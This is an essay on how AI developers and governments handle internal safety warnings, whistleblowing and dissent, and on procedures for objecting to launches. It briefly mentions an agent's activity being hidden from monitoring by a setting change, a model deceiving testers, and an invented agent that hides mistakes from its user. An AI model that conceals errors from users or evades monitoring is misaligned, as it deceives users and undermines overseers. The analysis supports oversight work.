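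Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, puts the equity he risked at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI had apparently used such terms since 2017, and by one estimate more than 500 people may have signed. Outsiders did not know about the terms because the people who had signed could not tell them.

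He disclosed his refusal on the forum LessWrong on 11 May, and Vox published Piper's investigation on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested he had known, since Altman and other executives had signed papers containing it. Within two weeks of the LessWrong disclosure, OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and released most former staff from it, ending a practice of about seven years.

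OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements in force. A non-disparagement clause stops people from criticising a company even when they use only public facts, whereas a confidentiality agreement protects the company's information. Kokotajlo could therefore say that he distrusted OpenAI, but he still could not reveal everything that had led him to do so.

Anthropic had similar non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and began removing them that June. Meta still enforces a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that an arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and that she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

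### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise that they would:

- neither make nor enforce agreements against criticism about risk, nor punish such criticism by taking vested equity;
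- set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support open criticism, provided that staff protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, but the signatories limited it. They agreed that staff should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. The remaining dispute is over who decides whether the process is adequate or has failed.

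An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company already had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which it had opened that April. But reports to the hotline go to OpenAI staff, and the letter had also asked for a route to regulators and independent experts.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and expanded it from three pages to thirteen in January 2026. Anthropic published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that separate, unpublished policies cover other misconduct at Anthropic. The table compares what the two companies promise.

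| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Any good-faith concern that its AI could harm customers, other people or society | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who receives it | The Compliance team, which may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not answer to the officer; a director can hear complaints about the officer |
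| Anonymity | Yes, with messages both ways | Yes, with messages both ways, through an outside company's software |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reports to regulators | Allowed without telling OpenAI | Allowed without going through Anthropic first |
| Deadlines | Two business days to acknowledge a report of misconduct, 30 days for an update | None stated |
| Appeal | None stated | None stated |

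OpenAI's definition is much broader. It would have covered the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o and the two employees who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. But its process for handling safety concerns is less impressive. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a report of misconduct leads to an investigation, but a safety concern leads to a review of whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation, and the deadlines in the table come from the part about misconduct. Someone who raises a safety concern learns only when the review has ended.

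Executives had already read the two employees' emails and replied that the tests had to go ahead. Compliance could have closed the matter after finding that the right people had made the decision. It could also have sent the complaint to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which would have been far more useful, but the employees had no right to insist on that.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, scored nine developers' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Small differences between these scores mean little. For example, the institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, nearly level with Anthropic's.

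Google's score depends largely on its survey answers to the institute, because Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud don't have one either, although some of them describe parts of their arrangements elsewhere. Meta publishes its harassment policy but not its whistleblowing policy, and says it is writing a procedure for AI risks. All nine developers scored zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, which would mean tracking how many reports they receive, how many reporters face retaliation and how satisfied reporters are.

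Staff may not trust even a good policy. *AI Companies*, part of AIWI's campaign for developers to publish their policies, quotes an insider who expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than open retaliation such as dismissal. OpenAI says its Compliance team may contact people 30 to 45 days after some investigations to ask about retaliation. That is too soon to catch a poor year-end appraisal, which staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said they had received for dissenting.

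### Dangers that break no law

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, such as fraud or discrimination. A company that tests a dangerous model with poor monitoring may not be breaking any law. William Saunders, a signatory of the Right to Warn letter, raised this problem at a Senate hearing in September 2024. According to UntoldMag, he wanted protection for people who report lawful conduct that puts the public at risk, and a list of officials who would understand such a report. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told the same hearing that vague laws were discouraging people from coming forward.

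California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It protects a "covered employee" who tells the authorities that a developer has violated SB 53 itself, or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts the public in specific and substantial danger. The employee does not have to show that the danger is illegal.

This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who stumbles on a danger may not be covered. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly. The danger must also be catastrophic, which SB 53 defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A report about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's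 account would probably not have met that threshold, even if the law had been in force in June 2025.

Staff may get more use out of the right to report violations. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee can report a company for breaking its own promise. If a company promises less, its staff can report less. If Anthropic's framework still included its commitment to pause, an employee who saw the company continue without the required safeguards could report that to the state's attorney general.

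Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and inform their officers and directors of reports and responses every quarter. Directors should therefore learn of a warning even if the executives who received it would prefer to withhold it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's policy mentioned neither the monthly updates nor the quarterly reports. OpenAI may provide them anyway, since the law applies regardless of the policy, but employees who read only the policy would not know to expect them. OpenAI seems to go beyond the law by opening its anonymous channel to everyone, whether or not the law covers them.

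Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, copies California's main employee protections. New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the same time and appears to have no equivalent clause, but the state's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

European protection covers more people. The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects those who report breaches of EU law, and according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, it extends to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. An appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders among the people these rules protect. The rules can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Reports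 must still concern a breach of law, but the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so neglecting a danger may itself be a breach.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill. It would protect good-faith reports of AI dangers, including security vulnerabilities, and agreements forbidding such reports would be unenforceable. Employees who suffered retaliation could sue in open court instead of going to private arbitration, and could claim double back pay. In December 2025 the publication Transformer wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass soon because the Trump administration was more interested in stopping states from regulating AI. Congress does not appear to have passed it since, and it will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends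 in early January 2027.

### What happened to people who spoke out

AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies. By March 2026 it had published accounts of 22 of them, six involving named people and sixteen involving anonymous sources. Four of the six cases with named people began with a complaint inside the company.

These people fared differently. Lukasz Krupski's reports about Tesla contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. Tesla put him under surveillance and sanctioned him. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but AIWI says he remains unemployed. Shane Jones warned the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept the product on sale, though some of its safety features have since improved. Jones still works at the company.

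AIWI reports that all six named cases had an effect on the company. This figure is much less encouraging than it looks, because AIWI counts public scrutiny as an effect and can only find cases that have become public. Someone who complained to a regulator and heard nothing more would probably not be in the collection. AIWI also invited the whistleblowers, but not the companies, to comment on the case studies.

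The sixteen anonymous cases in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* date from March 2025 to February 2026, and some of the disclosures plainly mattered. A Meta employee gave Reuters an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. Eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days, and METR corroborated their account.

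Other cases are a poor fit. One is about delays to a data-centre project, another is about founders leaving xAI, and some of the sources on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon were government officials. AIWI's summary attributes six cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list has seven and six. A company with many leaks may have worse safety practices, unhappier staff or more reporters covering it. The list is good evidence that anonymous disclosures can change what a company does, but weak evidence of how often they do or which company is worst.

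### How an outside route changes the inside one

An employee who can go outside may never need to. Suppose that acting on a warning would cost an executive 10 units in delay, while ignoring it would cost her 40 if the story came out. Ignoring the warning costs her more on average if the chance of exposure is above

10/40 = 25 per cent

A lifetime ban on criticism lowers that chance, and a protected route to a regulator raises it. The route can therefore make her listen even if nobody uses it. Some evidence suggests that organisations respond this way. OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy five months after the row over its exit agreements, and the State Department created its Dissent Channel partly because of leaks.

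But the executive can also reduce the chance of exposure by telling fewer people. Suppose each person who reads a risk assessment has an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing a hidden flaw. With 200 readers, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

With 20 readers it is 18 per cent. Fear of leaks can thus stop a warning from forming, and nobody would know what the company had missed. Anthropic stopped promising its full Risk Report to all staff with ordinary clearance, which shows that a company can have defensible reasons for moving in this direction.

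Companies can also try to identify employees who leak information. AIWI cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team fed news articles to a special version of ChatGPT, which compared them with internal messages, emails and documents to work out which employees had access to the leaked information. Such a tool could catch someone selling secrets to a competitor, but it could also frighten a tester who wants to tell a regulator about a dangerous model, because the tester cannot be sure whether the company is looking for people who sell secrets or people who report safety concerns.

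A leak to a newspaper probably damages trust inside a company more than a confidential report to a regulator does. James Ball, who wrote the Transformer article and has worked with many whistleblowers, says they usually go to the press as a last resort, after raising the matter informally and then through an official channel. If he is right, companies could prevent many leaks by answering the earlier complaints.

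American law gives people a reason to go outside sooner. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An employee who tells only her manager about a securities violation does not get that protection. AIWI cites figures showing that 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, and that people who had done so accounted for 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If those figures described the same group of people, reporting internally first would multiply the risk of retaliation by

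(95/75) ÷ (5/25) ≈ 6

The figures do not describe the same group, so the true ratio could be quite different. The direction is still believable, because a company can hardly punish someone for a report it does not know about. AIWI advises insiders with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before they tell anyone at work. This is sensible for the employee, but the company loses time it could have used to fix the problem.

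### The case for confidentiality

OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. It forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, citing the importance of its technology to national security. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because these could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

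The argument against letting employees disclose safety concerns publicly is strong where publication would be dangerous. METR found that changing one software setting hid an agent's activity from Anthropic's monitoring. If a newspaper had printed the details before Anthropic fixed the weakness, attackers would have learned about it. A worried employee may not be able to judge which details are safe to publish. Some people will also present ordinary grievances as safety concerns, and a company cannot function if any employee who loses an internal dispute may release its documents.

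None of this justifies banning criticism that reveals no secrets, as OpenAI's exit agreements did. Nor does it explain why so many developers keep their whistleblowing policies private, since instructions for filing a complaint contain nothing a competitor could use. One AI company nevertheless sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter for campaigning to have these policies published.

Confidentiality is also a weak argument against reporting to someone who can keep a secret. It is hard to find a recipient who is discreet, understands the technology and can act on the problem. A state attorney general can investigate and sue, but may have few staff who can judge whether a model is deceiving its testers.

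In 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo and their fellow signatories asked for an independent expert to whom employees could report concerns, and an outside auditor could fill that role. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, made voluntary safety commitments under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the six agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. To serve as that independent expert, an auditor would need to be open to any employee without a manager's permission and have the right to take a neglected warning to the board or the government. The company will also pay the auditor's fee, which gives the auditor a reason to soften its criticism. Barring the company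 from dismissing its auditor without telling the government why would reduce this problem.

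## How the cases compare and which designs suit AI organisations

In most of the nine cases, the outcome depended on what happened to the warning inside the organisation, although an outside auditor can revive a warning that a company has neglected.

| Case | Where advice failed or had protection | Design | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian department heads | Voicing may have suffered | Fixed-term contracts in place of tenure | Weak: mostly former secretaries' testimony |
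| New Zealand's ministerial advisers | Carrying failed, according to many officials | Political appointees in ministers' offices, under few rules | Weak to moderate: surveys of unrepresentative samples |
| Robodebt | Carrying failed, then weighing | Ordinary line management and in-house lawyers | Strong: two public inquiries with access to documents |
| NASA | Weighing had protection, but failed before Starliner's launch | Independent technical authority | Strong on the accidents, moderate on the design |
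| Nuclear regulator and State Department | Voicing and carrying had protection; weighing had some at the regulator | Dissent channels | Moderate: staff surveys and a few known cases |
| British directions and American AI waivers | Weighing and recording had protection | Written overrides | Strong that British records exist, weak that signing changes decisions |
| OpenAI | Weighing failed most often | Internal review by staff who could not stop a launch | Moderate: company accounts, leaked messages and untested lawsuits |
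| Anthropic | Voicing and carrying seem to work; weighing is uncertain | Risk Reports, a trust and embedded assessors | Moderate: staff statements and redacted outside reviews |
| Reporting outside a company | A last resort when the other steps fail | Whistleblower laws and company policies | Strong on OpenAI's exit agreements, weak on how often reports succeed |

Secure jobs make it easier to voice a warning but do little to get it delivered or considered, and the officials who held back advice in Robodebt mostly had secure jobs. Direct access to leaders helps a warning reach them. The Kabul embassy's cable reached the secretary of state because it bypassed everyone who might have softened it. Getting leaders to consider a warning fairly is harder than getting it to them. NASA's technical authorities can refuse to sign, and British permanent secretaries can make a minister sign, so in both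 places ignoring the specialist takes some effort. A route to a regulator or the press matters most when these other measures have failed, although the threat of exposure can also make leaders listen sooner.

The strongest case is for fixing how warnings are passed to people who can act on them, and the fix can be as simple as Australia's new rule on attaching legal advice to budget proposals. But the same fix would have helped less at OpenAI, where most of the known warnings seem to have reached somebody with the power to act. An organisation needs to find out where its own warnings stop before it copies another organisation's fix.

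All nine cases are public because something went wrong or because somebody published the records. They show how designs can work or fail, but not how often they do either. Nobody has compared otherwise similar organisations with and without each design.

### How a company differs from a ministry

Unlike British officials, engineers at AI companies usually have no duty to give frank advice, so they may be able to keep quiet about a danger without breaking any rule. But a company can write this duty into its contracts without waiting for a legislature, and can also require executives to respond to the advice.

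Pay in shares gives staff a stake in the launch. Take an invented engineer with $2 million in shares. Objecting will delay a launch and take 1 per cent off the company's value, which costs her $20,000. A disaster would halve the value and cost her $1 million. If she thinks only of her own money, she objects when the chance of disaster is above

20,000/1,000,000 = 2 per cent

Owning shares therefore gives her a reason to report a danger that could ruin the company, but no reason to report one that would hurt only people outside it. If the delay also postponed the company's public share offering, her threshold for reporting would be higher.

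AI researchers can move to a rival much more easily than a department head can find another department. This protects candour much as tenure does, because they have less to lose if they are dismissed. But it also makes leaving easier than arguing. If the most worried people leave, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, those who remain are more likely to agree with one another.

Trade secrecy mostly weakens safety warnings, because outsiders cannot check them and few insiders are allowed to see the evidence. Its one advantage is that freedom of information laws do not make a private company's staff wary of writing things down, though a court may still demand the company's files.

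A ministry may spend a year on a policy, while a developer may decide on a launch within weeks, which is too little time for a review like the nuclear regulator's. Objectors also benefit from speed, because staff can run thousands of tests on a model in a few days, and OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o in about a day. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot take them back, so it needs to hear objections before the launch.

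### What developers promise in writing

AI developers are under no constitutional duty, so the public has their published safety frameworks instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve of these in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

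One criterion was speak-up culture, or whether staff can report concerns safely. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 per cent, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75. OpenAI scored 25 because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy without promising no retaliation. Nearly all the others scored 10 or less.

These scores rate the companies' documents. xAI scored well despite having no public whistleblowing policy, and OpenAI scored badly even though its separate policy forbids retaliation. Anthropic's ratings appear to be based on a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026, but the current version keeps the anonymous reporting and the ban on retaliation that earned the score.

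The promises also focus much more on letting staff speak than on making sure they are heard. Anthropic's 90 per cent score was for letting staff report breaches of its policy. It scored 25 on whether anyone has the job of challenging management. The highest score on that measure was 50, and seven companies scored 10 or less. OpenAI was among those that scored 50, for its Safety Advisory Group, but its leaders can make decisions without the group.

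Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying its peers' best practice on every point would score 75 per cent for governance, compared with a median of 20 per cent. Most developers could therefore improve a good deal by adopting rules that competitors have already written down.

### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

Leaders who want a plan tested sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against it whatever they really think. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared this with real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her first experiment. Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. All of them favoured a low sum. The researchers had written the messages that appeared on the screens. In some groups, everyone agreed.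 In others, one person argued for a high sum, with the same arguments whether they were presented as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate appointed by the experimenter.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. People who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the view they already held, so the exercise seems to have hardened their opinion.

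In one experiment, assigning someone to argue a dissenting case removed the benefit of dissent, even when the group knew that the advocate believed the case. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument and one known to agree with it. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate.

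Nemeth's experiments counted thoughts and ideas, but a group can have plenty of both and still choose badly. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used a task with a right answer. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. On the full file, one candidate was clearly best, with seven good points and three bad, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of the file, in which the best candidate had three good points and three bad and each of the others had four good and two bad. The group could find the right answer only by pooling facts that individual members held alone.

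| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7 per cent) |
| They disagreed, and all of them were wrong | 12 of 46 (26 per cent) |
| They disagreed, and one of them was right | 26 of 42 (62 per cent) |
| Everyone had the full file | 19 of 19 (100 per cent) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody had the right answer, because people talked for longer and brought out more facts. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for groups that agreed. One of the groups that agreed exchanged no facts, because its members named their favourite, found that they agreed and ended the discussion.

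The third row is discouraging for anyone with a safety warning. Sixteen of the 42 groups with a member who was right from the start still chose the wrong candidate, even though the students had no boss in the room and no career at risk, and had been told that a best answer existed.

The benefit of disagreement when everyone is wrong is the least certain result. If disagreement made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 7 and 26 per cent would still turn up about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers also had to build the groups partly around people's existing preferences, so the assignment was not fully random. An experiment in 1985 found no benefit, with 12 per cent of the groups meant to disagree finding the answer, against 24 per cent of the others. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues say its attempt to create disagreement worked poorly. No direct replication of their own result seems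 to have appeared.

Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar puzzle to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Only about a fifth of their groups found the best candidate, so experience at the top of an organisation does not solve the problem. Some groups followed a procedure, either arguing for assigned candidates or listing pros and cons. Their members were more confident that they had weighed the options properly, but chose no better than the other groups.

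Some evidence supports appointing critics. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal friction. Coffeng and colleagues regard its sample as too small for firm conclusions. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that suited them.

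More argument is not necessarily better. Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025), in *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, pooled studies of working teams and found that conflict was associated with worse performance on average, even when it was about the task itself. The link varied widely between settings, and it may arise because failing teams argue more.

The practical lesson for a safety review is to find people who already have doubts and collect their opinions before the meeting, while those opinions still differ. Rotating the job of critic among staff who have no doubts will probably achieve little. Red teams, which attack a model to find its faults, are an exception because a successful attack is evidence whether or not the attacker was worried.

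### How often an objection is right

Even sincere and skilful reviewers will raise many false alarms if dangerous launches are rare. Suppose that 5 launches in 100 are dangerous, and that reviewers object to 80 per cent of those and to 10 per cent of the rest. They make

0.8 × 5 = 4 correct objections and 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 mistaken ones

so the share of objections that are correct is

4/(4 + 9.5) ≈ 30 per cent

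These reviewers are useful because an objection from them raises the estimated chance of danger from 5 to 30 per cent, and their silence lowers it to about 1 per cent. An executive, though, sees that seven in ten of their objections are false alarms. Three objections in a row will all be false alarms about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so an executive would be mistaken to stop listening after such a run.

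Whether such reviewers should only advise or be able to stop a launch depends on what mistakes cost. Let *D* be the cost of delaying a launch and *H* the harm that a delay prevents when the launch is dangerous. Suppose that, when reviewers can only advise, the chief executive heeds half of the correct objections and a fifth of the mistaken ones. She then prevents 2 disasters and causes 2 + 1.9 = 3.9 delays. If the reviewers could stop launches themselves, they would prevent all 4 and cause 13.5 delays. The power to stop is worth having if the extra harm it prevents is greater than the extra delay it causes:

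2*H* > 9.6*D*, or *H* > 4.8*D*

If a second chief executive were a much better judge, and heeded nine-tenths of the correct objections and the same fifth of the mistaken ones, the power to stop a launch would prevent only 0.4 more disasters and cause 8 more delays. That power would be worth having only if *H* were more than 20 times *D*. If a delay costs $10 million, reviewers under the first executive should be able to stop a launch only if it threatens more than $48 million of harm, and reviewers under the second only if it threatens more than $200 million.

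So no single rule suits every launch. If the worst likely result is an irritating chatbot, reviewers should only advise. If a model might help somebody make a pathogen, releasing it could do thousands of times more harm than delaying it, and reviewers should be able to stop the launch under either executive. Short holds are also easier to justify. A five-day delay does much less harm than a six-month one, which lowers *D* and makes it reasonable to stop a launch on weaker evidence while somebody checks.

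A second opinion also helps. If a panel agreed with nine-tenths of the correct objections and a fifth of the mistaken ones, 3.6 correct and 1.9 mistaken objections would remain, so about 65 per cent of the remaining objections would be correct. A company could therefore let one reviewer impose a brief hold but require a panel's agreement for a longer one.

### An objection at a developer

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) argues that AI companies' public-interest teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. Independence is only one of the parts needed, and an invented case shows how the parts could fit together.

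A developer plans to launch an agent that manages people's email and pays their bills. Before testing began, it decided that the agent may hide a mistake from its user in no more than 1 run in 1,000. With nine working days left, a tester finds 2 such cases in 400 runs. An agent exactly at that limit would produce two or more in about 6 per cent of such tests, so she has good reason to worry but can't prove that the agent exceeds the limit.

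| Working day | Who acts | What goes on file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tester files an objection, which goes at the same moment to the head of product, the head of release safety and the board's safety committee | The two cases, the harm she fears and the evidence that would change her mind |
| 2 | The head of release safety, who does not report to the head of product and earns no bonus for launches, imposes a five-day hold | The reason for the hold |
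| 2 | Three panel members read the evidence separately: one whom the tester suggested, one from another team and one embedded assessor | Each member's first opinion |
| 3 to 6 | Staff run 4,000 more tests, and the head of product replies | The results, the reply and the facts that both sides accept |
| 7 | The panel rules on the objection | Its finding and any disagreement among its members |
| 8 | The chief executive accepts the finding or overrides it | Her signed decision, which goes to the tester and the board that day |
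| 9 | The safety committee can reverse an override | Its reasons |

The new tests find 14 cases, or 3.5 in 1,000. The head of product points out that 11 of them are trivial errors, such as a misfiled email. The panel accepts this, but the other three concern payments, and the limit made no exception for small mistakes. The chief executive launches the email functions on day 10 as planned and holds back the payment functions until the company has fixed them.

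She could have launched everything, but only by signing an override stating that she had read the panel's finding itself and explaining why she was going ahead and what result would make her withdraw the agent. The override would lapse after 90 days. British ministers relied on one signature for the Rwanda scheme while the evidence changed, and the time limit would stop her from doing the same. For a danger that could kill many people, she would also need the full board to vote for the override after hearing from the outside assessor.

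If someone misses a deadline, the hold continues and the matter goes to the safety committee, which has two days to decide. Otherwise the easiest way to defeat an objection would be to leave it unanswered. The tester can go to the regulator at any point without telling anyone at the company.

The procedure also has to allow objections from people who have not found a fault, such as the two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring. These people should ask for a specific check, and the head of release safety should order it or refuse in writing.

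Somebody outside the tester's management line then compares her next two appraisals and share awards with those of her colleagues.

### An objection at a benefits agency

A government agency can usually wait longer, but the people it assesses cannot switch to another provider, and the company that built the system may hold much of the evidence. Suppose a benefits agency has bought a system that flags suspicious claims and automatically suspends payment on them. National use will begin in week 12. During a trial, a caseworker notices that many of the flagged claimants are seasonal workers who reported their earnings correctly.

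She files an objection in week 1. It goes to the head of the agency, the chief lawyer and a reviewer in another department. The chief lawyer has a week to send all three of them any legal advice the government already holds on the subject, including drafts. In week 2 the head of the agency replies in writing and lets the trial continue, but orders staff to stop suspending payments.

By week 5 the reviewer has had staff check 500 flagged claims by hand, and 90 of them turn out to be correct. That is 18 per cent, give or take about three percentage points. The agency expects 20,000 flags a year, which would mean

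0.18 × 20,000 = 3,600 people

losing money they were entitled to. The supplier has to hand over its own error data by the same date, because the agency made that a condition of the contract. An independent lawyer gives a written opinion on whether the agency may suspend a payment before a person has looked at the claim.

In week 6 the objection, the test results and the legal opinion go to the minister in one file. Her political adviser may add a note but may not remove or rewrite anything. The head of the agency recommends that a caseworker check every flag before any payment stops.

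If the lawyer thinks the original plan is lawful, the minister has until week 8 to choose it by signing a direction. The direction covers 5,000 claims or six months, whichever comes first, and she has to sign again if the error rate goes above 18 per cent. The agency publishes the direction and sends the whole file to the ombudsman. If the lawyer thinks the plan is unlawful, the minister cannot authorise it and has to ask the legislature to change the law.

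The agency should use this procedure for any automated system that can cut off a payment. This includes simple software like Robodebt's, which the American rules on high-impact AI would not cover.

### Box-ticking, obstruction, leaks and rivals

Staff could complete every form in these two examples without anyone thinking harder about the danger, much as some of the Dutch board members followed a procedure and made no better decisions. Auditing the paperwork would not reveal the problem. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve developers promised no internal audit, and that the outside reviews Anthropic had promised covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

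A better check would be to plant ten known faults a year in models under test, without telling the reviewers. The developer could then record how many faults the reviewers notice, how many they report, how many reports reach the board and what the board does. If reviewers noticed eight and the board heard about three, the company would know which step to repair. It would also help to use the forms only for launches that someone objects to, so that signing them does not become routine.

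An obstructive reviewer could use the same procedure to delay everything. The design limits this because holds expire, objectors must say what would satisfy them, and the chief executive can override most findings. A second objection on the same point should need new evidence, and someone other than the manager concerned should judge whether it is new. With 70 per cent of good objections turning out to be mistaken, a company tempted to remove a reviewer whose objections keep failing would need a long record to tell whether that reviewer was bad or unlucky.

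Written objections can also leak or turn up in a lawsuit. A developer can put the dangerous technical details in an annex that only the panel and the decision-makers read, and circulate the rest more widely. The legal risk is harder to remove. A company that investigated an objection and answered it can show a court that record, but one that expects to ignore objections has good reason to prefer that nobody writes them down.

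Competition is the hardest of these problems, because a company bears all the losses from its own delay but only part of the harm from a dangerous launch. Suppose it bears a tenth of the harm. In the example with the less discerning chief executive, the power to stop launches is worth having for society as a whole once *H* is 4.8 times *D*, but for the company alone only once *H* is 48 times *D*. When *H* is between 4.8 and 48 times *D*, reviewers ought to be able to stop the launch, but a company looking after its own interests would rather let it through.

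Developers also watch what their competitors do. Stelling and colleagues note that a revision of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a launch on the grounds that it adds little to the risk competitors already create. If one developer lowers its standards, the others can then lower theirs without breaking a promise.

A rule that applied to every developer would reduce this pressure, since a developer loses less ground to rivals during a five-day hold if they face the same holds. An article in Lawfare proposes a model from American finance, in which an industry body writes binding rules that a government agency must approve. Every major AI developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates some of their safety work, but membership is voluntary and the forum has no legal authority or government supervision. The minimum standards due under the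 White House accord could include a hold and a signed override, though the accord is also voluntary.
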